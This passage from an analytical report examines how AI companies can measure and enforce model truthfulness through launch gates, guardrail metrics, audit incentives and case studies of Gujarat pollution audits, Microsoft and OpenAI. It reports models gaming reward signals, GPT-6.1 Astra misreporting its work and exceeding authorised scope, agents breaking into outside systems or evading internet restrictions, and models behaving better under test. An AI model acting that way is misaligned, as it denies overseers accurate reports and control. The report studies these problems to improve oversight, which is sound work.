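Results from the API also changed over time. In tests from August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour (such as disagreeing with a delusion). When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the 14 scenarios in October, the ratio was roughly reversed, although the model's name was the same.

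The audit covered only 56 conversations, all with a simulated user, and the graders looked for sycophancy and encouragement of delusions, not factual errors. These differences may not be the same size for other subjects or current models, but the reversal is too large to ignore. Even a perfect audit applies only to the version tested. Auditors can reduce this problem by testing the product that users see, recording the date, and repeating the test after every update. Outside auditors can do this reliably only if the company announces its updates.

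## How can honesty measures be built into launch rules and team goals?

A verified hallucination count changes the product users get only if someone acts on it. A company can include the count in an overall score, use it as a launch gate, or add it to the goals managers use to judge a team. The same count can lead to opposite decisions under different rules.

### A score and a gate can disagree

In this invented example, a company measures satisfaction on a 100-point scale, and its current model makes 3.0 verified errors per 100 answers. Under a weighted score, the company takes the change in satisfaction, subtracts 2 points for each additional error per 100 answers (or adds 2 for each fewer error), and releases the update if the total is above zero. Under a gate, it releases any update that raises satisfaction, as long as errors rise by no more than 0.3 per 100 answers.

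| Change in satisfaction | Errors per 100 answers | Weighted score | Decision by score | Decision by gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 3.0 to 3.6 | 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 | Release | Block |
| +0.4 | 3.0 to 3.25 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | Block | Release |
| −1 | 3.0 to 2.2 | −1 + 1.6 = 0.6 | Release | Block |

The score lets higher satisfaction make up for more errors at a fixed rate. In the first update, a 4-point gain in satisfaction easily outweighs the extra errors, although a chatbot that gives a million answers a day would make 6,000 more of them daily. To stop this update, the company would have to subtract more than 6.7 points for each percentage point increase in errors. Nobody has an objective way to choose between a penalty of 2 and a penalty of 7, and a team that wants to launch will argue for 2.

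The gate prevents large losses of truthfulness but doesn't reward gains. The third update cuts errors by more than a quarter, yet the company rejects it because users like it slightly less. The company could combine the two rules by blocking any update that adds more than 0.3 errors and applying the score to the rest. It would then release only the third update.

A gate that compares each version only with the previous one would also let errors double over ten updates, each within the limit of 0.3. The company can prevent this by setting a ceiling on errors or by always comparing new versions with the same earlier version.

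Combining several measures into a single score also has practical problems. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, explain that the music service Spotify uses separate tests because a good overall score takes long research and wide agreement within a company, and staff may struggle to understand the result.

Teams could also replace the satisfaction metric with one that conflicts less with honesty. Anderson and colleagues suggest measuring later outcomes, such as whether users regret a decision or make progress towards their goals. But the company would have to follow users for days or weeks, which is too slow for many launch decisions.

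### Guardrail metrics

Companies that run many A/B tests already use gates of this kind, which they call guardrail metrics. At Spotify, a team chooses success metrics that it hopes to improve and guardrail metrics that must not get much worse. For example, a team trying to increase the time people spend on music might use podcast listening as a guardrail, in case people switch from podcasts to music. Spotify recommends a release only if at least one success metric clearly improves, every guardrail passes, no metric clearly gets worse, and the experiment itself passes its quality checks.

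An AI company could add verified errors as a guardrail, but its auditors would have to check answers from both groups of users.

Each guardrail has to pass a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that the update is not worse by more than an agreed margin. A team that checks few answers will usually fail this test. With an ordinary test, which looks for evidence that the update is worse, the same team would usually find none and go ahead.

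Suppose auditors check 2,000 answers from each version and find error rates of 3.0% for the old version and 3.6% for the update. With one-sided tests at the usual 5% level, the margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points, so the true change could be between a fall of 0.3 points and a rise of 1.5. The increase in errors is not significant in an ordinary test, but the update fails a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.3 points because a rise of 1.5 points is plausible.

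Strict margins need large samples. To have an 80% chance of passing an update that is no worse than the old version, auditors can adapt the earlier formula for comparing two versions:

n = 6.18 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / m²

The margin m replaces the difference between the error rates, and 6.18 replaces 7.85 because the test is one-sided. The table assumes that both rates are 3%.

| Largest rise allowed (percentage points) | Answers needed from each version |
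|---|---|
| 1.0 | about 3,600 |
| 0.5 | about 14,400 |
| 0.3 | about 40,000 |

If auditors give both versions the same prompts, and both fail on the same 2% of them while each fails alone on another 1%, about 13,700 prompts are enough to test for a margin of 0.3 percentage points. A company that announces a strict launch rule but checks only 500 answers will still either block nearly every launch or quietly ignore the rule.

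Under a non-inferiority test, the old version stays in place when the sample is too small to decide. The team can check more answers, or keep the update with a small group of users while auditors collect evidence, as in the gradual releases that Anthropic now promises for Claude Code. But the team shouldn't keep adding answers and retesting until the update passes, since each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. It should fix the sample size in advance or use a sequential test, which allows repeated looks at the data.

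Adding guardrails makes it harder to release even harmless updates. If a harmless update has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, its chance of passing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Schultzberg and colleagues show how to correct this. To keep the overall chance at 80%, the company has to design the success test and each guardrail so that the update has about a 98% chance of passing each one. For the error guardrail, this takes more than twice as many answers. The company doesn't need a stricter standard of evidence for each guardrail, because a bad update has to pass all of them.

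### Goals for teams and staff

Staff goals affect which updates a team proposes and how hard it argues for them, though they don't decide any particular launch. A team that earns a bonus for user satisfaction would want to release the first update in the example. If its goal also required errors to stay at or below 3.3, the team would have a reason to fix the errors before release.

Some companies already reward staff for this kind of work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on responsible AI, which covers fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns. In some recent studies, companies counted careful documentation of ongoing model tests towards employees' performance targets, which motivated employees to keep up a laborious task.

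Other rewards discourage caution. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers, who set a product's priorities and prepare it for release. One said "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". In a survey of 303 people in product roles, 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly.

Few public companies tie executives' incentives to AI. *AI in Incentive Plans*, by the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer, found that 58 out of about 2,500 did so, mainly to increase adoption, efficiency or business results. The examples include a retailer and an insurer, so these figures are weak evidence about companies that build AI models.

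Tying pay to a low hallucination count is risky. The count is noisy, so the model of the engineer with two tasks implies that pay should depend on it only weakly. A bonus for a low count also gives the people who know the test best a reason to manipulate it. A safer goal is to complete audits on time and fix the errors they uncover. Managers can also reward staff for finding errors, but should count only serious, confirmed ones, or staff may fill their reports with trivial errors such as wrong middle initials.

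### Lowering the count without telling more truth

A team can lower its hallucination count without making its model more reliable. Some ways of doing this require no dishonesty from the team, because the model can learn them in training if the count is part of the reward signal.

| How the count falls | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| The model declines more questions | Report the share of questions answered beside the error rate, and set a minimum |
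| The model gives vaguer answers | Check whether each answer contains the information the user asked for |
| The team tests easier questions | Have outsiders draw a hidden sample with fixed shares of easy and hard subjects |
| The team narrows its definition of an error | Fix the definition before testing, and recount old answers after any change |
| The team tunes the model to the checker | Have people recheck random verdicts, and keep the launch checker out of training |
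| Managers discourage reports of errors | Have independent auditors look for errors, and let staff report outside the product team |

The choice of test questions can greatly change the measured error rate, even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model makes errors on 1% of easy questions and 11% of hard ones. If 20% of the sample is hard, the overall rate is 3%. If the team cuts that share to 10%, the rate falls to 2%. Even a hidden sample needs to be replaced regularly, because a team that sees which answers failed can train the model on those questions.

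Abstention is just as easy to exploit. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a 50-question test in which models were told to abstain when they lacked evidence. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini then gave no hallucinated answers, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. A team reporting only hallucinations would record a perfect score and miss these unnecessary abstentions.

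*Do I Really Know?* (2026) proposes a measure called F1, which combines precision, the share of the model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the questions it knows that it actually answers. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. If it answers 75 and gets 57 right, its precision is 76%, its recall is 95% and its F1 is 0.84. If it answers only 20 and gets them all right, its precision is 100%, but its recall is 33% and its F1 is 0.5. Auditors can't directly observe what a model knows, so most launch rules would do better with separate limits on errors and abstentions.

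Vague answers can escape both limits. *KARL* (2026), a paper on training models to recognise what they don't know, describes this happening when a second language model judged each answer as right, wrong or abstained. The model in training learned to write ambiguous answers. The judge could count these as right if they included the correct answer and as abstentions if they didn't, so the model avoided the penalty for errors. The researchers therefore used fixed phrases such as "I don't know" to identify abstentions, and asked the judge only whether the remaining answers were right.

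A model can also lower its error rate by adding true but irrelevant statements. If one claim in ten is false, adding ten obvious truths cuts the rate from 10% to 5%, but the reader still gets the same false claim. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports this behaviour in a model trained with a reward that ignored relevance. Its scores for precision and detail rose, but its answers beat the original model's in only 36.9% of comparisons. When the researchers combined rewards for factuality and relevance, precision rose by 23.1 percentage points and the new model won 54.4% of comparisons.

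Tuning to the checker is the hardest of these to detect, because the checker's figures improve. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), on training with automatic checkers, defines reward hacking as a rise in the share of answers the checker accepts while the share that is correct falls. Suppose the checker first accepts 75 of 100 answers, of which 70 are correct, and after more training accepts 82, of which 66 are correct. The reported acceptance rate has risen by 7 points even though 4 fewer answers are correct. A team would discover this only by rechecking accepted answers.

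A company shouldn't count a fall in staff or user reports as evidence of fewer errors, because the figures don't include problems that people were discouraged from reporting. Some studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed recommend giving staff a way to raise concerns outside the company when internal routes fail.

### What a strict gate costs

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is the clearest public example of a company using honesty test results to decide whether to launch a model. Drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. The model also went beyond the tasks users had authorised, and recent incidents with OpenAI's agents may have influenced the decision,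 so dishonesty alone may not have been enough to stop the launch.

The decision had a downside for users. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing one. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. OpenAI plans to keep developing the underlying model, so users may get these improvements later.

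Delaying a launch can sometimes leave people with worse errors. For example, a limit on total errors could block an update that halves the number of wrong drug doses but adds more wrong film dates. Separate limits for serious and minor errors would solve this problem, but no set of limits will cover every case, so the company also needs a procedure for exceptions.

False alarms are unavoidable. A non-inferiority test with an 80% chance of passing a harmless update blocks one such update in five, and engineers who see this happen repeatedly will stop trusting the test. To reduce false alarms, the company can check more answers or use fewer guardrail metrics. It could also allow a single retest on a fresh sample, as long as it writes this into the launch rule beforehand.

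A launch rule that limits only errors also encourages teams to build models that decline to answer too often. A minimum answer rate guards against this, but someone still has to decide how many useful answers are worth losing to prevent one error. Jain described a similar difficulty in keeping an agent within its permitted limits while letting it work through obstacles.

The most serious objection to strict launch rules is that users may leave for a less careful competitor. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Anthropic released a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day OpenAI's decision became public. If enough users switch to a model that makes more errors, strict rules could increase the total number of false answers people receive.

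In the worked example, this would happen only if many users left. Suppose the competitor's model makes 5 errors per 100 answers. If the company releases the update, all users get 3.6 errors per 100 answers. If it blocks the update and a share x of users switch to the competitor, the average is 3.0 × (1 − x) + 5x, or 3 + 2x. This exceeds 3.6 only if more than 30% of users leave, which seems unlikely over a 4-point difference in satisfaction. But the losses could add up over many blocked updates, and if the competitor made 10 errors per 100 answers, the threshold would be about 9%. The objection is therefore strongest when a company's competitors are much less truthful, and rules that apply to all companies would weaken it.

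### Who should be able to stop a launch?

In most companies, the people who want more testing don't control the schedule. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, and over 120 of them mention that employers give responsible AI work less priority than other AI development. The staff who do this work often have to fit it within timelines and budgets set by product teams, which leaves time only for superficial tests. When the work would cost money or delay a launch, leaders often resist it.

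A company also can't assume that product managers will stop a bad release. Earlier interview studies, from 2023, found that engineers and ethics specialists saw product managers as the people who decide. But the managers Smith and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as upholding standards set by their leaders. Some assumed that another team had dealt with the problem. One said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this." If everyone thinks this way, a product can pass through several teams without anyone checking it.

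The survey offers some evidence that leaders' rules make a difference. Respondents whose employers had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of testing it with deliberate attacks. If 5% of people without a policy ran such tests, that odds ratio would imply that 43% of those with one did, which is about 9 times the rate rather than 14. Respondents reported both the policies and the practices themselves, and careful companies may have more of each. Many worked in fields such as manufacturing and retail, so the result may not apply to companies that train large models.

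In the same survey, 77% said they or their team were unclear about what responsible use involved. A numerical gate can remove some of this uncertainty if leaders set it before they see the results. If they wait, they can choose a margin that lets the update through.

These findings suggest separating the measurement of errors from the launch decision. The auditors who count errors should report to someone outside the product team, and their pay and promotions should not depend on the launch. An update that fails the gate should stay unreleased by default, so no junior employee has to argue for a delay. The review found that smaller companies have even more trouble supporting this work. They could hire outside auditors or have two product teams audit each other.

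One named executive who doesn't run the product should be able to overrule the gate, and should have to give the board written reasons, along with the auditors' own report, before the launch. This is better than giving auditors the final veto. Auditors have the least to gain from a launch, which is a reason to give them the veto, but if they are judged only on errors, they have little reason to care whether answers are useful. A product team judged on satisfaction has the opposite problem.

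The company should also record what happens after each exception. If error rates stay low after launch, the gate was probably too strict. A gate does little to control launches if the executive overrules it whenever a deadline approaches.

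## Do audits and honesty measures change what teams do?

A company can adopt audits, launch gates and honesty goals without changing how its teams behave. It could test these measures well by judging a randomly chosen half of its product teams partly on verified error counts, then comparing how the two halves test and release their models. None of the studies discussed so far did this. The closest evidence comes from pollution audits in India, where researchers changed how auditors were assigned and paid, then measured how honest the audits were and how the factories behaved. Microsoft and OpenAI are more like the companies this report is about, but neither case has a comparison group to show what would have happened otherwise.

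### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants likely to pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor, who measured its emissions on three visits and reported the results to the plant and the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether changing this arrangement would make the audits more honest.

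The old system already had safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports risked losing their certification. Yet auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (such as soot and dust) when the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped measurements. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

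The researchers studied 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the auditor reported. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

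Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than readings far below it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, they still found more truthful reports under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. The same firm's honesty varied from plant to plant, depending on who had chosen the firm and whether anyone might check its report.

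Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they couldn't measure the effect of each one. However, Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking proper measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not taking them, while the fee rose by only 21,000. An auditor could have made more money by accepting the higher fee and still inventing the readings, so higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the results. They argue that the parts of the system depend on one another. Rechecks are a weak incentive as long as a reputation for leniency brings in customers,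 and random assignment isn't enough if the fee doesn't cover the work.

The experiment's data are incomplete because roughly 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit report in a given year. Auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so plants could turn on their pollution controls for the visit. Duflo and colleagues expected this to happen more under the new system, if anything, which would make that system's effect on reported pollution look smaller than it was. AI auditors face the same problem when a model detects a test and behaves better during it.

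### Applying the experiment to AI audits

An AI company that chooses and pays its own auditor gives that auditor a reason to be lenient, as the plants in Gujarat did. AI companies could instead pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors. Gujarat's three-year limit on keeping the same auditor failed, which suggests that making companies change auditors regularly wouldn't be enough, because a lenient auditor would still attract other customers.

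Audits of chatbots should be easier to recheck than audits of factories. Emissions vary from day to day, so two honest teams can get different readings at the same plant. An auditor can save a chatbot's answer so that a second team can check exactly the same words.

The accuracy payment for AI auditors would need a different formula, based on their individual verdicts rather than the total number of false statements they report. In Gujarat, the researchers averaged the differences between the two sets of readings across pollutants, so an auditor who overstated one pollutant and understated another could be rated accurate. Similarly, an AI auditor who missed ten false statements and wrongly flagged ten true ones would report the right total, but 20 verdicts would be wrong and the company would have the wrong list of faults to fix.

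The false readings just below the limit also suggest a simple check for AI audits. If a launch gate allows 3.3 errors per 100 answers and audit after audit reports 3.2, somebody outside the company should recheck those audits first. The pattern could be innocent, since a team may stop fixing errors once it reaches the limit, but a recheck would show whether the reported error rates are accurate.

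Other features of the experiment are harder to reproduce. The auditors and the colleges measured the same pollutants with the same equipment and procedures. Auditors of a chatbot have no instrument for measuring truth, and experts disagree about whether some of its claims are true. The experiment also drew on 42 audit firms in its first year. Far fewer organisations can evaluate advanced AI models, and only a few companies build them. Even if an independent body assigned evaluators to companies, an evaluator would expect to work with the same company again soon and might soften its findings to keep good relations.

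The biggest difference is in the penalties. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off, and it recorded 4,269 actions against the plants in the study between 2008 and 2011, from warning letters upwards. A company that honestly counts its chatbot's false answers faces no such penalty unless a law or a launch gate imposes one. The experiment is strong evidence that better incentives can make auditors more truthful, but it suggests that companies will act on accurate results only if bad ones carry a penalty.

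Even then, some companies may respond more than others. The plants with the highest emissions changed the most, and a launch gate likewise gives a company already within the limit no reason to improve. A company that wants steady improvement would also have to reward it, but truthfulness is hard to reward because it is hard to measure.

### Microsoft's security goals

Microsoft has tried to reward security, a similar goal, since 2024. Security is hard to measure because a year without a serious break-in may result from good work or luck. It can also delay releases, since engineers can often finish a feature sooner by leaving a weakness in place.

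In May 2024 Charlie Bell, who led Microsoft's security business, promised to base part of senior leaders' pay on progress towards security plans and milestones, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft is tying executive pay to security performance*. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to put security before new features when the two conflicted. Both steps followed a 2023 breach in which hackers believed to be Chinese broke into the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including senior US officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, investigated the breach and called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate", GeekWire reports.

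In August 2024 Microsoft extended the policy from executives to all other employees by making security a priority in their performance reviews. Neglecting security could affect promotions, pay rises and bonuses, according to Personnel Today's *Microsoft links security to employee performance reviews*. Microsoft did not tell GeekWire how large the effect on pay would be.

Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement to shareholders gives the weight and score of each part of Nadella's cash bonus for the year to June 2025. The target was $7.5 million, three times his salary, and each part could pay up to 200% of its share of the target. The amounts in the last column are calculated from these figures.

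| Part of the bonus | Weight | Score | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and operating income | 70% | 117% | $6.14 million |
| Security | 10% | 140% | $1.05 million |
| Products, customers and stakeholders | 10% | 160% | $1.20 million |
| Culture | 10% | 155% | $1.16 million |

Most of Nadella's pay came in shares, and the German article *Microsoft-Aktie dreht auf* puts his total pay at about $96.5 million, so the security payment was about 1% of the total. If the board had scored his work on security at 100% instead of 140%, he would have received $300,000 less, or about 0.3% of his pay.

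A small payment isn't necessarily a mistake, because Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that pay should depend only weakly on a noisy measure. But the model also implies that a company should then reward competing tasks less strongly, and most of Nadella's bonus still depended on revenue and operating income. His pay fell to $90.6 million the following year, and Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* attributes the smaller bonus to declining revenue from Xbox, Microsoft's games business.

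The board's reasons for the security score were mostly about effort. It cited the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on the company's security programme, progress in each of the programme's six areas, work with governments, and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. Revenue and operating income had numerical targets, but the board used its own judgement to score security. Relying on judgement protects Nadella from losing pay because of an unlucky break-in, but it also lets the board reward him for work that left customers no safer.

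The proxy statement also shows that usage figures have affected executives' pay at Microsoft, which sells AI products. One reason the board gave for Nadella's score on products and customers was that the company's Copilot apps, its AI assistants, had passed 100 million monthly active users. In an earlier set of executive share awards, growth in monthly use of Teams, the company's workplace chat and meeting software, made up 20% of the score for fiscal 2023. This evidence doesn't establish that the engineers who train Microsoft's models have similar incentives, or that anyone released a less truthful model because of such incentives.

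### Did the security goals work?

In November 2025, Microsoft reported that five of the 28 objectives in its security programme, the Secure Future Initiative (SFI), were nearing completion and 12 had made significant progress. According to its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three had reached their target, three were nearing completion and 12 had made significant progress. The number with at least significant progress had therefore risen from 17 to 18.

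Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that login that resists phishing (tricking people into giving away their passwords) now protects 99.97% of user-device pairs at the company, and that Microsoft has closed off public access to more than 732,000 of its resources. These figures come from the company itself, and they count protective measures rather than break-ins. Microsoft points out that serious failures rarely come from a single missing protection, because attackers combine several small weaknesses. The company could therefore complete almost every objective and still suffer a serious attack.

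We also can't tell how much of the progress came from linking security to pay. The programme began in November 2023, six months before Microsoft announced the link. The company also appointed deputy security chiefs in its product groups and moved thousands of engineers onto security work, and either step might have produced most of the progress. The review board's verdict was independent, but it came before the change in pay. A similar outside review after the change would be much better evidence than Microsoft's own counts.

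Microsoft's experience shows that a large company can put a hard-to-measure duty into its staff reviews and keep working on it for more than two years. For truthfulness, the equivalent goal would be to audit every update and fix the errors found. An AI company could then report that it had audited 99% of its updates, but users would also need to know whether they were getting fewer false answers.

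### OpenAI's record since May 2025

In May 2025, OpenAI promised that hallucination and deception could block a launch. It has continued to publish test results for both, including in its report on GPT-6 Astra. These results let outsiders compare models, but OpenAI can publish a bad result and launch anyway.

GPT-5.1 Thinking made false claims more often than the model it replaced, according to figures OpenAI later published with GPT-5.2. A release rule that allowed no increase in hallucinations would have blocked GPT-5.1 Thinking.

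This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, which never required each model to be at least as truthful as the last one. A rise of 0.4 percentage points in false claims may have seemed too small to justify a delay, and OpenAI may have run these tests after GPT-5.1 was already in use. The case mainly shows that the promise ruled out little, since OpenAI set no public limit that a model could fail.

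The promise to take testers' doubts more seriously is even harder to check. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI said it needed to be critical of metrics that conflict with hands-on testing. To check whether it has done this, outsiders would need to see what testers said before each launch and how managers responded. For example, OpenAI could publish each year how often testers recommended delaying a launch and how often it delayed one. These two figures would make the promise much easier to assess without revealing trade secrets.

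### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The model would have replaced one that was less than four weeks old.

Rai reports that the model misreported its work and exceeded its authorised scope, and that OpenAI's Saachi Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in either respect. According to Digital Trends, the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user for permission, and it used outside tools and services when this could be unsafe.

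The model may have exceeded its scope partly because it had become less likely to give up when it reached an obstacle, which gave it more opportunities to do something the user didn't authorise. If OpenAI had judged the model only by how many tasks it completed, this persistence might have looked like an improvement with no drawbacks.

OpenAI has not said how often the model failed, how much worse it was than its predecessor, or what result would have been good enough. So we don't know whether the model missed a fixed threshold or managers weighed the results and decided against it. The news articles all rely on one Wall Street Journal report, so their agreement adds little confirmation.

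The decision is consistent with OpenAI's May 2025 promise, since deception was one of the problems it said could block a launch. But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Its agents had recently broken into outside systems, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. A week before the decision, an agent in training had also got around restrictions on its internet access. It was a different model, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, but the incident probably made managers less willing to take risks.

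OpenAI also lost relatively little by waiting, because it could keep offering GPT-6 Astra and plans to use the same underlying model for later versions of GPT-6. A company would find it harder to hold back its first new model in a year.

The case is good evidence that a model's dishonesty about its own work can help stop a launch. It is weaker evidence that hallucination counts can do so, because none of the failures Jain described involved false statements about the world, such as a wrong drug dose. Companies may take dishonest agents more seriously because an agent that hides its actions can do damage before anyone notices. A false answer about history usually harms only the person who relies on it, though a chatbot may give the same answer to thousands of people.

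Engadget reports that OpenAI will look for the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour. This training could teach the model only to pass the tests it failed, so OpenAI should judge the next version on new ones. If GPT-6.1 Astra lied about skipped steps in coding tasks, for example, OpenAI could test its successor by having it summarise documents it had not finished reading.

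### Outside evaluators and voluntary pledges

AI companies also face pressure to let outsiders check their work. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Altman called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a "great idea", according to Koch and two co-authors, who support whistleblowers at AI companies.

On 29 September OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks its commitments faces no legal penalty, though President Trump described them as "morally binding".

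If each company chooses and pays its own evaluator, the accord will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Many auditors there filed false reports when nobody checked their readings, even though they risked losing their certification. The arrangement may work somewhat better in AI, because evaluators such as METR have a reputation for independence to protect. That reputation is a stronger safeguard if another organisation regularly repeats part of the evaluator's work and publishes any differences it finds.

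Access alone may not be enough either, because an evaluator inside an AI company often needs staff to explain which tests exist and where the results are, whereas Gujarat's auditors could take their own samples from a chimney. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers two days after the accord is therefore relevant to its pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for an outside evaluator investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Another, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

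Koch and co-authors treat the dismissals as evidence that self-policing doesn't work, but that conclusion depends on whether the researchers mishandled sensitive information, which they deny. A company can have good reasons to protect information about its models even while cooperating with evaluators. OpenAI could tell staff in writing what they may share with evaluators, so that they don't risk their jobs by guessing.

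The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals more directly with staff incentives. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and to give risk assessors enough independence to be unbiased. However, the chapter is about severe, large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. These risks include harmful manipulation, which might cover some kinds of deception, but the chapter doesn't require companies to reward staff for reducing ordinary false answers.

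The American pledges have a similar limitation. An evaluator could examine a company's defences against cyberattacks and never check whether its chatbot gives correct medical advice. If the companies want outside audits to improve truthfulness, they will have to ask evaluators to check it.

They will also have to arrange audits often enough. An annual audit of a single version would have missed four of GPT-4o's five major updates. Microsoft similarly found that security protections last only if they are "continuously validated, not periodically audited".

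Evaluators who already work inside a company could add regular rechecks with little extra work. Suppose the company's own auditors judge 5,000 claims before a launch, and the evaluators recheck a random fifth of them, as in Gujarat. At five minutes each, the 1,000 rechecks would take one person about 83 hours, or roughly two weeks. The company and the evaluators would have to agree in advance how much disagreement is acceptable and what happens to the launch if there is more.
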